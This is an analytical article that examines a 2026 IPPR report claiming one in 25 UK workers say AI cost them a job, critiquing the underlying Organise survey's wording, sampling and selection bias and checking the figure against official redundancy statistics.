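# The 2026 IPPR report on AI and worker power, and its finding that one in 25 UK workers say AI cost them a job

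## What the report says and who stands behind it

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left British think tank, published a report on artificial intelligence (AI) and work on 29 May 2026. The report, *Strike while AI is hot*, argues that workers' power will help decide who gains from AI, so British law should give workers more power over how employers introduce it.

The report's headline figure comes from a survey in which 4% of workers, or one in 25, said they had already lost a job because of AI. In the same survey, 21% said AI was making their job worse, 20% said it had improved their working lives, and about half said they had no say in decisions about AI at work. IPPR's press release (2026) gives all of these figures except the 20% who reported an improvement, a figure that comes from coverage in the British newspaper Eastern Eye.

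The omission matters because 21% and 20% are practically the same. Anyone who read only the release would think the survey results were heavily against AI. The report's author, Joseph Evans, gave a more even account in *Why AI presents benefits and risks for jobs, wellbeing and society*, where he wrote that "roughly equal numbers" of workers found AI was improving or worsening their experience of their job, and that far fewer said it had replaced them.

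The figures appear to come from a survey that Organise, an online platform where British workers campaign together, ran among its users in November 2025. The answer options in Organise's *Worker power in the AI era* (2025) included "I've lost my job because of AI" and "AI is making my job worse", which closely match IPPR's wording. In the survey, 51.5% said that they had no say and found out after others had decided, and a further 22.2% said they had not much say. "Half have no say", if anything, understates this, since only about 17% reported some influence or a lot.

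### IPPR, Evans and the TUC

IPPR has been a registered charity since 1988. Its *Trustees' annual report* (2024) describes it as the leading progressive think tank in the UK, and in the press release IPPR takes credit for ideas behind several of the current Labour government's policies, including changes to the fiscal rules and the National Wealth Fund. If even part of that is right, its proposals have a better chance than most of reaching ministers. The timing would be awkward, however, because the government wants businesses to adopt AI faster. Chancellor Rachel Reeves has called AI "the defining technology of our era", Eastern Eye reported.

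IPPR takes no money from political parties and has a committee to guard against party bias, but it does have a political outlook. Throughout the report's summary, it addresses "progressives" and tells them what they should do. The report is best read as an argument for a policy, supported by a survey, rather than as a neutral study of the labour market.

Evans is a research fellow in IPPR's economy and environment team, where he leads the work on shifting economic power to workers and citizens. He trained in history and politics, according to IPPR's staff profile, *Joseph Evans*, which also lists his earlier reports. In one from May 2025, he argued that workers need a meaningful voice over surveillance technology. He had therefore reached much of the 2026 report's conclusion six months before Organise ran its survey. That is ordinary for a think tank, but it suggests that the survey illustrates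 the argument and did not prompt it.

The report is also associated with the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of 47 British unions with 5.3 million members in total. Eastern Eye described the study as "backed by" the TUC, which could mean anything from endorsement to funding. The visible support is a statement in IPPR's press release from Paul Nowak, the TUC's general secretary, calling for AI to be "designed, governed and negotiated by and for workers". The release names no funder.

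The TUC gives IPPR a small amount of money. IPPR's *How we are funded* lists the TUC among its 2024 donors, in the band from £5,001 to £10,000. The National Education Union gave more (£10,000 to £20,000), and the largest donor, the Laudes Foundation, gave between £550,001 and £600,000. IPPR spent £1.748 million in the first four months of 2025, or about £14,600 a day, so the TUC's 2024 contribution would not have covered one day of spending at that rate. The list stops at 2024 and does not divide the money by project, so it doesn't show who paid for the 2026 report or rule out the TUC. On this evidence, "backed" means "endorsed", and the report's funding remains unknown.

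The TUC had been making much the same case as IPPR for some time, which may be a more interesting connection than money. In an earlier press release, which cites polling from July 2025, the TUC warned of jobs "degraded or displaced" while shareholders get richer, and Nowak (2026) called for a pro-worker AI strategy in a speech in Blyth, in north-east England, that February. *Artificial intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, the TUC's submission to a parliamentary committee, asks for statutory bargaining over new technology and for worker-elected directors to hold a third of board seats in firms with more than 250 employees. IPPR also wants new bargaining rights and workers on boards.

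IPPR goes further than the TUC by proposing a fund that would directly help unions, because workers could spend it on union membership, among other things. The TUC has a stake in the outcome, so its endorsement should not count as independent confirmation, though this does not make the argument wrong.

### Three things AI can do to a job

IPPR sorts the effects of AI on work into augmentation, degradation and displacement. Augmentation means that AI helps workers do more or better work. One respondent told Organise that AI now does the boring and repetitive tasks and pulls information from several systems to make reports, leaving more time for work that needs thought.

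Degradation is the use of AI in ways that make a job worse, for example through closer monitoring or a faster pace. A community nurse in the National Health Service said AI had taken over the planning and allocation of calls, so on some days staff could travel more than 60 miles in a shift.

Displacement means AI replacing a worker's job or paid commissions. A freelance translator told Organise that AI had "pretty much replaced" the job. Like the other two examples, this is one person's account, without an employer's or client's version.

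The categories are useful but they overlap, and the same job may involve both augmentation and degradation. The TUC cites Ada Lovelace Institute research on social workers who use AI to transcribe and summarise their meetings. The tools cut paperwork and give social workers more time for the people they help. But social workers remain legally accountable for the AI's mistakes, so they now also have to check case records for errors.

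The same AI ability can lead to different results in different firms because firms choose how to use it, and IPPR's whole case depends on that choice. In the legal sector, Evans writes, anecdotal evidence suggests that AI takes routine tasks off junior staff and frees them for more valuable work. A firm could instead use that ability to hire fewer juniors, and workers elsewhere described AI replacing junior roles, according to IPPR's release.

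### The argument, step by step

Set out in order, the case runs as follows:

1. AI can augment, degrade or displace human labour, and nothing fixes in advance which of these it will do.
2. Which one happens depends on how developers design the technology and how firms deploy it.
3. How firms deploy it depends, at least in part, on how much power their workers have.
4. So the law should give workers more power over AI at work.

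Statements 1 to 3 are empirical claims, and evidence could count against any of them. Statement 4 is a recommendation.

The claim that AI can have all three effects is the easiest part to accept, because a few sound examples of each effect are enough to show that it is possible.

The claim that deployment decides the outcome is harder to establish, and the TUC's own submission gives a reason for caution. Citing a 2026 analysis by Alex Imas and Soumitra Shukla, the TUC explains that displacement depends on whether automating one task makes the worker more valuable at the rest, whether higher productivity brings in enough extra demand to keep people in work, and how many different tasks the job contains. A trucker's job has few core tasks, so it is easier to automate than a job built on judgement and relationships. Employers can redesign jobs to some extent, but they cannot make customers buy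 more. Technology and markets limit firms' choices, and if those limits are tight, workers' power can change little.

The report's argument depends on the claim that power shapes how AI is deployed, which IPPR states more strongly in the press release than in the summary. In the summary, IPPR writes that the distribution of gains will depend "in part" on the strength of workers' power. In the press release, it drops "in part" and writes that AI's impact "depends on who holds power" over its introduction. The weaker version is hard to dispute, but the stronger one needs evidence that workers with more influence get better outcomes from the same technology.

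The survey does not provide that evidence, although one pattern in it is suggestive. Organise found that employers were more likely to consult senior or specialist staff, and that workers in senior or office-based roles were the ones who described AI improving their work. This pattern fits IPPR's argument, but it could also arise because senior people tend to have jobs that AI helps with and employers consult them because they are senior. Separating the two explanations would require comparing workers of similar rank and occupation, some with a say over AI and some without, but Organise published only the totals for each question.

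Nowak argues from history instead. In his statement for IPPR's release, he describes the Industrial Revolution as fifty years of stagnant wages and soaring profits, which ended when the labour movement shifted the gains towards workers. His argument also depends on two empirical claims, that wages and profits moved in this way and that organised labour changed their course.

These claims support changing the law only if two further assumptions hold. The first is a value judgement that the gains from AI ought to be widely shared even if employers lose some freedom to act, which many readers will accept. The second is an empirical claim that new legal rights would give workers real influence. IPPR asserts that they would, but a duty to consult, for instance, requires an employer only to inform workers and hear them out, and leaves the decision with the employer.

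Within firms, IPPR wants ministers to make employers disclose their use of AI and consult their workers, "or even negotiate", about introducing it. It also proposes new bargaining rights for unions, seats for workers on company boards, and a British form of co-determination, a system that gives workers legal rights to share in company decisions. Outside the firm, it proposes "portable benefits" that workers keep when they change jobs. A worker support levy would pay for these benefits. Workers would use a digital wallet to choose how to spend the money on training, advice or representation from accredited organisations, including unions.

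### From "surveyed workers say" to "UK workers lost"

In the survey, 4% of respondents said they had lost a job because of AI. This does not establish that 4% of UK workers have, because the respondents were users of a campaigning platform who chose to take part, and they may not represent the whole workforce. They may also be wrong about the cause. Workers also told Organise that managers use AI to justify staffing cuts, and where that happens, a worker may sincerely blame AI for the loss of a job that would have gone anyway.

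Eastern Eye made only one of these two jumps. Its article opens by suggesting that AI may be affecting employment "across the UK", then gives the figure as 4% of "workers" without mentioning how many people answered or how Organise found them. It kept the words "say" and "believe", so it did not state outright that AI had caused the job losses, though a hurried reader could easily infer this. Four per cent of the whole British workforce would be more than a million people, which would be hard to reconcile with Evans's view that macroeconomic evidence does not show AI "replacing humans en masse".

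IPPR did little to help journalists avoid this, as its release gave no sample size, date or method for the survey. IPPR also wrote that the workers its authors spoke to described job losses as "already commonplace", which is a strange description if the figure is one in 25.

The release has a similar problem with its other large number, IPPR's estimate that AI could eventually displace up to eight million UK jobs. Evans uses the same figure for jobs that could be "exposed" to AI if its capabilities develop significantly, and adds that the effect on them is far from predetermined. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could perform or change, and an exposed job may disappear, get worse or become more productive. "Exposed" fits the report's argument better than "displaced", because workers would have nothing to bargain over if all eight million jobs were certain to disappear.

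## How the survey produced its figures

Shared wording is the evidence that IPPR took its figures from Organise. Evans lists six things workers said they needed to feel supported at work in the era of AI, including "A community or network of other workers in my situation". All six appear word for word in Organise's question on the same subject, where the only other option is "Something else". Organise also asked people how they would spend £10 a month on support at work, an odd question for a survey about AI unless someone already had a scheme like IPPR's portable benefits in mind.

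Six matching phrases are very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the questions are almost certainly the same. The respondents probably are too, but this is unconfirmed, and IPPR could have put the questions to another group or adjusted the answers. Evans introduces the results with "when we asked workers", which would fit a survey that IPPR and Organise designed together, but IPPR's release credits no partner and Organise's document does not mention IPPR. The percentages give only weak support for a match, because Organise drew several of its main results as bar charts without printing the values. The scales of those charts are consistent with IPPR's numbers, and the 51.5% who told Organise they had no say fits IPPR's "half".

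### Two surveys, 2,000 people

Organise writes in its introduction that it ran two surveys, each with 2,000 respondents, and in its two-sentence methodology note that 2,000 workers took part in two surveys. This could mean that 4,000 people answered one questionnaire each, that 2,000 answered both, or something in between. The references suggest that one questionnaire was about AI and the other about support at work, but Organise doesn't show which questions belonged to which. If the same people answered both, Organise could check whether those who said AI was making their job worse were also the ones who wanted more support, but nobody could check this if the two groups were different people.

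In the rest of the note, Organise claims that respondents are "representative across sectors, industries, employment type, gender, disability and job level", but doesn't say which population they represent. Most readers will assume it is the UK workforce, but a sample could match Organise's own membership on all six traits and still differ considerably from the workforce. Organise also doesn't publish a comparison of the sample with official figures, so readers have to take the claim on trust. The list leaves out age, region, ethnicity, education and union membership, and the lack of union membership seems a serious gap in a survey about workers' power.

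Organise discloses less about its survey than professional pollsters expect. The *Code of Ethics* (2026) of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) covers all survey researchers, members or not, and commits members to transparency. The association's template for reports, *AAPOR Required Disclosure Elements*, calls for the dates of data collection and a sample size for each list or panel. Organise gives a month and a round number. It leaves out how it invited people, how many it invited, how many answered each question, and whether it weighted the answers, that is, counted some people's more heavily so that the sample resembles the population. AAPOR has no authority over a British campaigning platform, but a figure as small as 4% is hard to judge without these details.

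Another survey of Organise's members is much better documented. In *Take it or leave it*, a briefing for the Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards, Simms and Slaughter (2026) analysed answers from 2,000 members who worked as employees in cleaning, hospitality and warehousing. Organise recruited them through its platform. Simms and Slaughter weighted the answers to match official totals for age, gender and industry, and listed traits they could not correct for, such as ethnicity, qualifications and migration status. They also warned that people who join Organise may differ from other workers in ways that weighting would not fix.

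### One question with seven answers

The job-loss figure comes from a single question, "How do you feel about AI and your job?" Organise offered seven answers, some about things that have already happened and others about what people expect.

| Answer offered | What it describes | Share reported by IPPR or the press |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I've lost my job because of AI | A past event | 4% |
| My job has changed because of AI | A past change, in either direction | None |
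| AI is making my job worse | Present experience | 21% |
| AI already helps me at work | Present experience | 20%, or part of it |
| It's going to help me at work | A prediction | Possibly part of the 20% |
| I don't think it will make a difference | A prediction | None |
| Something else | Anything | None |

Organise marks several other questions as allowing more than one answer, but not this one, so people probably had to choose. A worker who lost a job to AI, found another and now gets useful help from AI would have had to leave out either the job loss or the help. Some people who had lost jobs may therefore have ticked something else, which would make 4% too low.

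Workers could answer that they expected AI to help, but not that they expected it to do harm. A worried worker whose employer had not yet adopted AI could tick "Something else", or could tick "AI is making my job worse" even though that answer describes the present. If many chose the second, 21% is too high as a measure of what AI is doing to jobs now.

Organise set no time limit for the response "I've lost my job because of AI" and did not define a job, so a freelancer who had lost most of their commissions could reasonably have ticked it. So could an employee whose manager blamed AI for a cut that had other causes. Organise writes under the chart that self-employed and junior workers "report rapid job losses", but one of the two people it quotes in support, a BBC journalist, was describing the automation of junior roles in general. An observation about colleagues doesn't belong in a count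 of people who have lost their own jobs.

The 20% is harder to match to an answer. None of the seven answers reads "AI has improved my working life", which is roughly how Eastern Eye describes the figure. It could be the share who ticked "AI already helps me at work", or it could also include those who ticked "It's going to help me at work". In the second case, the comparison with 21% sets present harm against a mix of present and expected help. If, for illustration, 13% ticked the first answer and 7% the second, the fair comparison would be 21% against 13%, and Evans's "roughly equal numbers" would be wrong. Evans describes workers saying that AI "was improving" their experience, which suggests the 20% covers only "already helps", but one verb tense in an opinion article is weak evidence.

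The three published figures add up to 45%, whatever the 20% includes, so at least 55% of respondents chose none of those answers. They thought AI would make no difference, said their job had changed, or chose something else (perhaps "It's going to help me", if the 20% excludes that answer). IPPR's release and the coverage don't discuss this group, although it is larger than the others combined.

The percentages are also shares of everyone who answered, including people with no AI at work. A museum cleaner told Organise that AI could not be used in the job. Organise did ask whether people's workplaces used AI, but it published neither the results nor a breakdown of the other answers by workplace. If half of the respondents worked somewhere that used AI, and all the complaints came from them, 21% of all respondents would be 42% of the people in those workplaces. That would be far more worrying,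 but the same calculation would also double the share of people AI helps.

### What chance alone could do

Even a random sample differs from the population by chance. Pollsters call this sampling error, and its size depends on the number of respondents. If a share p of n randomly chosen people give a particular answer, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). In about 95% of such samples, the true share will lie within 1.96 standard errors of the result.

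Four per cent of 2,000 is 80 people. The standard error is √(0.04 × 0.96/2,000), or 0.44 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from about 3.1% to 4.9%, or from one worker in 32 to one in 21. IPPR's 4% could be rounded from anything between 3.5% and 4.5%, which widens the range to between 2.7% and 5.4%. If Organise's sample were random, we could therefore conclude that a few per cent of workers would say AI had cost them a job.

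The gap between 21% and 20% is another matter. Each respondent could probably give only one of the two answers, so an extra person in one group is a person who cannot be in the other, and the two shares tend to move in opposite directions. This makes the gap less certain than either share on its own. Writing p₁ for the first share and p₂ for the second, the variance of the gap is

[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + 2p₁p₂]/n,

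where the last term in the brackets reflects the opposite movement. This simplifies to [p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²]/n. With shares of 0.21 and 0.20 and 2,000 people, the standard error is the square root of 0.4099/2,000, or 1.43 points. The gap is therefore 1 point, plus or minus 2.8.

Eastern Eye's claim that more workers say AI has made their jobs worse than better is, at most, true of the people who answered the survey. The gap in the sample is about 20 people, and the true difference could be nearly 4 points in one direction or nearly 2 in the other. Organise would have needed around 15,700 respondents to distinguish a 1-point gap from chance.

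IPPR could make a stronger argument from the same numbers. Losing a job is surely worse than having a bad one, so the 4% should be counted with the 21%. That gives 25% reporting harm and 20% reporting help, a gap of 5 points plus or minus 2.9. In a random sample this would be a real difference, and it would be larger if some of the 20% were only hoping for help. This reading is fairer than "evenly split" or "more worse than better" if the sample resembles the workforce.

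There is some disagreement over whether to run these calculations on people who volunteered to take part. AAPOR (2016) lists the random-sample formula among several ways to express the precision of such surveys. Langer (2026), a pollster, quotes a much blunter AAPOR statement that reporting a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample is "misleading". The ranges above are best taken as the minimum uncertainty in Organise's figures, because its method of recruitment adds a kind of error that the formula does not measure.

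### Who answers an Organise survey

Selection bias occurs when people with one experience are more likely to take part in a survey than people with another. A small difference in willingness can greatly change the share of respondents who give a rare answer. If 2% of UK workers had lost a job because of AI, and they were twice as likely as other workers to join Organise and answer its survey, they would make up 0.04/(0.04 + 0.98), or 3.9%, of the respondents, and the headline figure would still be one in 25.

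Working backwards from a survey result of 4% gives a different true share of people who had lost jobs for each assumption about how eager they were to answer.

| Likelihood of answering, compared with other workers | True share behind a 4% result |
| --- | --- |
| Three times as likely | 1.4% |
| Twice as likely | 2.0% |
| Equally likely | 4.0% |
| Half as likely | 7.7% |

These numbers range far more widely than the 3.1% to 4.9% that sampling error alone would produce, and a larger survey would not bring them closer together. If Organise had recruited 200,000 people in the same way, the sampling error would have been below a tenth of a point, but the result could still have been double the true figure. The gap between 21% and 20% is even less reliable. If people whose jobs AI had made worse were just 10% more likely to answer than people it had helped, the true order would be reversed.

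The economists Dominitz and Manski (2024) argue that pollsters should report a "total margin of error" that includes problems like this. They base it on the mean square error, which is the variance of an estimate plus the square of its bias. The standard error of the job-loss figure is 0.44 points. If the bias were 2 points, the square root of the mean square error would be 2.05 points, so almost all the uncertainty would come from who took part. Dominitz and Manski recommend using the largest plausible error, but Organise has published so little about its recruitment that any limit on the bias would be a guess.

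The bias probably inflates the job-loss figure, because people tend to come to Organise when something has gone wrong at work. According to Startups Magazine's *Worker-led network Organise reaches 1.7 million workers in the UK*, its founders had both experienced harassment in earlier jobs, and they had the idea for the platform after an employer fired a pregnant friend of theirs. The magazine counts survey responses among the "actions" that members take, along with signing petitions and writing to chief executives. The Independent reported that one campaigner chose Organise because it would let her keep in touch with everyone who signed her petition and ask them to do more. Some of the people who receive Organise's surveys are therefore probably on its list because they once signed a petition about work.

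The subject of the survey may have added to this. Organise decided to ask about AI after it noticed a sharp rise in members discussing AI at work. Members with experiences of AI to report had more reason to open the survey than members who had barely noticed it. That would raise the figures for both harm and help, and lower the share answering "I don't think it will make a difference". Because Organise is a campaigning platform, the figures for harm would probably rise more.

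Some of the bias could run the other way, because someone who has lost a job may stop using a platform built around workplaces or ignore a survey addressed to workers. The finding that half have no say over AI could also be biased in either direction. Simms and Slaughter point out that Organise's members are engaged in workplace issues and may feel more powerful than the typical worker, in which case the share of all workers with no say would be higher. But they add that members may have joined because they were treated unfairly, which would have the opposite effect.

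Simms and Slaughter's survey results on collective bargaining differ from official data, and it is hard to tell why. In official data, collective agreements cover 9% of jobs in hospitality, 14% in cleaning and maintenance, and 38% in warehousing. Among Organise members, 24% of hospitality workers and 36% of cleaners said collective negotiation helped to set their pay, more than double the official shares, but only 28% of warehouse workers did. The survey's question was broader because it also counted informal action by groups of colleagues. That should raise the figure in every sector, so it can't explain the lower figure in warehousing. Either Organise's members differ from other workers in ways that vary by sector, or many of them don't know how their pay is set. An adjustment that corrected the figure for one sector could make the figure for another less accurate.

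Being representative by gender or job level does not solve this. According to the *AAPOR Report on Online Panels*, researchers broadly agree that volunteer panels have significant biases, and demographic weighting is one attempt to reduce them. Weighting works to the extent that the volunteers in each group resemble the rest of that group. A shop worker who joined Organise after a dispute with a manager would be weighted like any other shop worker, but may have little in common with those who never had a dispute.

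Dutwin (2025), who runs a survey panel at the research organisation NORC, concedes that volunteer samples often come close to reliable national benchmarks, but finds that they become less stable for smaller groups. Organise makes many claims about smaller groups, such as disabled workers, freelancers and people in retail, but gives no numbers for any of them. The 4% who said they had lost a job to AI come to about 80 people, so dividing them by sector and type of employment would leave only a handful in most groups.

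Some people click through surveys without answering truthfully, and Pew Research Center warns that their answers cause especially large errors on questions about rare attitudes and behaviours. If 100 of Organise's 2,000 respondents had ticked one of the seven answers at random, about 14 of them would have chosen "I've lost my job because of AI", and they would account for more than a sixth of the headline figure. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) reports that one of three methods for screening out such people made the results worse by removing genuine respondents. Bogus answers usually come from people who take surveys for money, and Organise mentions no payment, so bogus answers are probably a smaller problem here than the question of who joins.

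On balance, the survey seems more likely to overstate job losses than to understate them. But nobody has measured the size of the bias, and the better test is to compare the result with redundancies and other surveys.

### Say, power and support

Organise presented three of its other results as pie charts, with percentages to one decimal place. The decimals probably come from the charting software. In the chart on how much say workers have, the five figures exactly match the result of scaling the whole numbers 51, 22, 9, 9 and 8, which add up to 99, so that they total 100. If that is how they were produced, the original figure for "None" was 51% rather than 51.5%, which makes no substantive difference.

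The same arithmetic matters more for the other two charts, which show answers to "Do you think AI could increase your power at work?" and "What would help you feel more confident about AI at work?"

| Question and answer | Printed by Organise | Probable original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power: No | 62.9% | 56% |
| Power: Not sure | 16.9% | 15% |
| Power: Yes | 11.2% | 10% |
| Power: Yes it already is | 9% | 8% |
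| Confidence: Knowing AI won't be used to monitor or replace workers | 33.9% | 63% |
| Confidence: Clear rules or agreements on how AI affects jobs | 25.3% | 47% |
| Confidence: Better information about how AI is used | 19.9% | 37% |
| Confidence: Being involved in decisions about AI | 16.7% | 31% |
| Confidence: Something else | 4.3% | 8% |

The probable original percentages for the power question add up to 89%, perhaps because 11% of people skipped it. Those for the confidence question add up to 186%, which would make sense if people could tick several answers and the software then scaled the total down to 100%. Organise doesn't say that people could choose more than one answer, so this is an inference from the numbers and could be wrong. If it is right, Organise's chart understates the demand for involvement by almost half.

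Most respondents, whether 56% or 63%, did not think AI could increase their power at work. Organise did not ask whether AI takes power away from them, and a worker who expects AI to leave the balance of power unchanged would answer "No" to the question it did ask.

The question about having a say has a similar flaw. Respondents could choose "None - I find out after decisions are made", but there was no answer for people whose employer had made no decisions about AI, or who had no employer. Some of the 51% may be museum cleaners and freelancers rather than people whose managers left them out. Even a generous allowance for them would leave a large number of workers who learned about AI systems after the fact.

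IPPR draws a further conclusion, that workers want this to change. In the summary of its report, IPPR writes that they "want the power to both shape and adapt to AI's impacts", and Evans writes in the release that they want a meaningful say over how AI affects their jobs. The most direct test is the question about what workers need to feel supported at work in the age of AI, for which Evans gives the results:

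- Fair pay and a secure job: 29%
- Safeguards against unfair uses of AI: 24%
- Legal help with a worker's own problems: 18%
- Training for new types of work: 17%
- A say over how employers use AI: 16%
- Contact with workers in a similar position: 12%

Having a say comes fifth out of six options, but it is practically tied with training and legal advice, and its 2-point gap with legal advice is within sampling error. Pay and protection are clearly ahead of it, by 13 and 8 points, each with a margin of error of about 3 points. Five out of six respondents did not tick having a say, even though they were users of a campaigning platform, who might be expected to care about influence more than most.

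The percentages are surprisingly low. Organise notes that people could tick as many answers as they liked, yet the six shares add up to only 116%, or little more than one answer per person. It is hard to believe that 71% of workers, free to tick everything, felt no need for fair pay and job security. Perhaps most people ticked only their top priority, or many skipped the question and Organise counted them in the total anyway. In either case, 16% underestimates how many workers would like a say. The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages.

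Direct questions produce much higher figures. In a poll for the TUC, reported by the local news site About Manchester, half of the public agreed that workers and unions should have an equal say with business in shaping the future of AI in the UK, and 17% opposed it. Simms and Slaughter found that 86% of the Organise members they surveyed wanted more say over how their pay is set. People can agree with a proposal without giving anything up, whereas choosing from a list makes them weigh it against other things they want. Together, the two kinds of result suggest that most workers would welcome a say over AI but few would put it first.

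People may also ask for less than they want. Simms and Slaughter found that women, younger workers and people on zero-hours contracts, who typically have the least power at work, were the least likely to want more say over their pay. In interviews, some workers seemed unable to imagine having any. Organise heard from workers who feared repercussions if they questioned AI. A worker who expects to be ignored or punished for speaking up has little reason to tick "a say". IPPR could fairly argue that the low ranking is a symptom of the problem it wants to solve, but that argument would work equally well whatever the ranking was.

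IPPR's better reply is that workers with a say over AI could use that influence to secure the things at the top of the list, such as protected pay and an end to unfair monitoring. But there are other ways to secure them. Under "Something else" in the confidence question, many workers suggested government intervention, and one media employee asked for legislation against misuse. The most popular answer to that question was knowing that AI would not be used to monitor or replace workers. A right to consultation would only let workers ask their employer for that assurance, but a law banning certain kinds of monitoring would give them part of it directly.

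## Checking the job-loss figure against redundancies and other surveys

If 4% of the whole UK workforce had lost a job because of AI, that would be about 1.38 million people, based on the House of Commons Library's figure of 34.62 million people in work in July to September 2026. Organise ran its survey about a year earlier, when employment was some 427,000 lower, but using that earlier figure only reduces the total to 1.37 million.

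The simplest way to check that number is to compare it with redundancies. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimates these from the Labour Force Survey, a large household survey, by counting people who report a redundancy, voluntary or not, in the three months before their interview. The count includes redundancies from every cause, such as mergers and shop closures, so those due to AI can only be part of it.

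| Period | Redundancies, all causes |
| --- | --- |
| December 2022 to February 2023 | 88,000 |
| September to November 2023 | 93,000 |
| December 2023 to February 2024 | 110,000 |
| December 2024 to February 2025 | 117,000 |
| September to November 2025 | 145,000 |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | 136,000 |

The 110,000 figure comes from an ONS bulletin of April 2024, and the 136,000 figure from one two years later. The other four were calculated from the changes the ONS printed beside those two, so later revisions may have changed them slightly.

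The first five periods average about 111,000 redundancies. At that rate, there would have been roughly 1.3 million in the three years from December 2022, just after the launch of ChatGPT, to November 2025, when Organise ran its survey. A more cautious method is to assume every quarter was as bad as the worst. City AM's *Redundancies hit highest level since pandemic as unemployment climbs higher* gives 156,000 for August to October 2025, and twelve quarters like that would make 1.9 million.

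If 4% of the workforce had lost jobs to AI through redundancy, AI would have caused every redundancy in the country for three years, or nearly three-quarters of them on the cautious count. Neither is credible, because too many redundancies have other causes. Retail and hospitality have had the largest recent falls in payrolled employment, and the Institute for Employment Studies' *Labour Market Statistics, September 2026* (2026) links these to weaker consumer demand, rising costs and low business confidence.

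With 1.3 million redundancies as the total, each assumption about AI's part in them gives a different share of the workforce.

| Share of redundancies due to AI | People over three years | Share of the workforce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 130,000 | 0.4% |
| 25% | 330,000 | 1.0% |
| 50% | 660,000 | 1.9% |
| 100% | 1.3 million | 3.8% |

Selection bias explains only part of the gap between the survey result and the redundancy figures. Even if it doubled the survey result and the true share was 2%, AI would still need to have caused about half of all redundancies.

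The rise in redundancies gives another rough guide to job losses from AI. If AI caused the whole increase since early 2023, the redundancies above the starting level of 88,000 a quarter would add up to about 270,000 by November 2025, or 0.8% of the workforce. AI could have caused more than this if redundancies from other causes fell, but the estimate is probably generous because it attributes none of the rise to higher labour costs or weak demand. Redundancies also fell in April to June 2026, according to *Labour market remains steady* (Woolacott, 2026), although one quarter's change is weak evidence.

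The official figures are also uncertain. The estimate of 136,000 has a margin of error of 26,000 either way, and the House of Commons Library warns that the Labour Force Survey is less reliable than usual because fewer people have been responding to it. Responses were lowest in July to September 2023, in the middle of the relevant period. Still, errors of this size could not turn a small fraction of redundancies into nearly all of them.

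Employers' redundancy plans support the same conclusion. Employers flagged 315,605 jobs for potential redundancy in 2025, according to an analysis by the advice firm Liquidation Centre reported in HRreview's *Redundancies rise as 327,000 job losses forecast for 2026*. If employers had made all of those cuts, and all because of AI, the total would have been 0.9% of the workforce.

### What a redundancy count misses

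Organise's respondents may still have answered honestly, because "I've lost my job because of AI" covers much more than redundancy, which is only one way for an employee to lose a job.

Freelancers are the largest group missing from the redundancy figures. A client who stops commissioning translations or illustrations does not make anyone redundant, and IPPR mentions AI replacing freelance roles. But there are too few freelancers to account for the difference between those figures and the survey. In September 2026, the ONS reported that self-employment jobs had fallen by 43,000, or 1.0%, which implies a total of about 4.3 million. If AI had caused a quarter of all redundancies, the remaining million or so people in the survey's 4% would be equivalent to about a quarter of the self-employed. Even if selection bias had doubled the survey result and AI had caused only a tenth of redundancies,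 about one self-employed person in eight would have had to lose their work to AI, which is plausible for translators but not for a group that also includes plumbers, taxi drivers and hairdressers.

Other people could have reported losing a job to AI without appearing in the redundancy figures. An agency might have stopped offering a temp shifts, or an employer might have let a short contract lapse. Someone could also have lost a second job to AI while keeping their main one. In early 2024, 3.6% of people in work had a second job, according to the ONS.

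The time periods also differ, because the ONS asks about the previous three months and Organise set no limit. The three-year total above is an attempt to allow for this, but a respondent could have been thinking of an automated phone system that replaced a call centre in 2015. Organise did not define AI, so respondents had to decide for themselves whether such a system counted.

All these differences make Organise's category wider than the official one, so its figure should be somewhat higher than the redundancy figures. The 4% is less implausible as a measure of any work ever lost to anything a worker would call AI, but this breadth also makes it less useful, because most people who read "one in 25 have lost their job because of AI" will picture recent dismissals.

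### Who knows why a job went

AI caused a job loss if the worker would still have the job without AI, but nobody observes that alternative. The worker sees a manager's announcement and perhaps some new software, and the manager may have had several reasons for the cut. If sales fell by a tenth and the firm also bought a chatbot, there may be no single correct answer, even for someone who has seen the accounts.

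Employers also have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Investing in new technology is a more flattering explanation for job cuts than losing customers. *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (King's College London, 2026) reports that 64% of employers in the university's April 2026 survey said investors, shareholders or senior leaders were encouraging them to use AI. A manager under that pressure can present an ordinary cost cut as progress in adopting AI. Workers told Organise that this happens, but their accounts can't show how often.

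Even a modest rate of false blame could distort the result, because redundancies with other causes are likely to far outnumber those caused by AI. Suppose AI caused 10% of the redundancies over the three years, affecting 0.4% of the workforce, and every worker affected knew it. The other redundancies would come to about 3.5%, and if one in five of those workers wrongly blamed AI, they would add 0.7%. A representative survey would then find 1.1% of workers saying they had lost a job to AI, nearly three times the true share, and most of them would be mistaken. If people who blamed AI were also three times as likely to answer, the result would be about 3%. Including some freelancers could raise it to 4%.

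Those rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But the example shows that one in 25 workers could say AI cost them a job even if AI caused only a small minority of redundancies.

The figure can also understate AI's effect on jobs. A translation agency that never used AI may close after losing its clients to automated services, and its staff might blame the economy. A company might also use AI to get the same work from fewer people and not replace staff who leave, which reduces the number of jobs without anyone losing one.

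The people who lose out are the ones the company would have hired. They can't truthfully say that they have lost a job because of AI, and most will never learn that a vacancy might have existed. This could matter a great deal in the current labour market, which the CBI (2026), a federation of British businesses, describes as "low hire, low fire". King's cites a June 2025 finding by the job site Adzuna that entry-level roles had fallen by 32% since ChatGPT launched. When King's asked the public why entry-level vacancies had declined, only 10% named AI as the main factor, while 31% blamed a combination of causes.

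The public might be right to be cautious. Smaller firms tell the ONS that higher labour costs may be holding back their recruitment, and separating that effect from AI's would require comparing firms or occupations. The 4% figure cannot serve as an upper limit on the harm because, although it probably overstates how many people have lost an existing job to AI, it leaves out people who were never hired.

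### What employers say they have done

Employers should know more than workers about why they cut jobs, even if they have reasons to answer less than candidly. The King's tracker is the most relevant survey because it covers what employers have already done. The polling company Opinium questioned 506 decision-makers at UK businesses with at least 11 employees between 16 and 29 April 2026, and 22% said they had made roles redundant or reduced hiring because of AI. The share was 9% among small employers and 29% among large ones. Duffy, Simperl and Cohen (2026) published the results in *AI and the future of work* ten days before IPPR's report came out.

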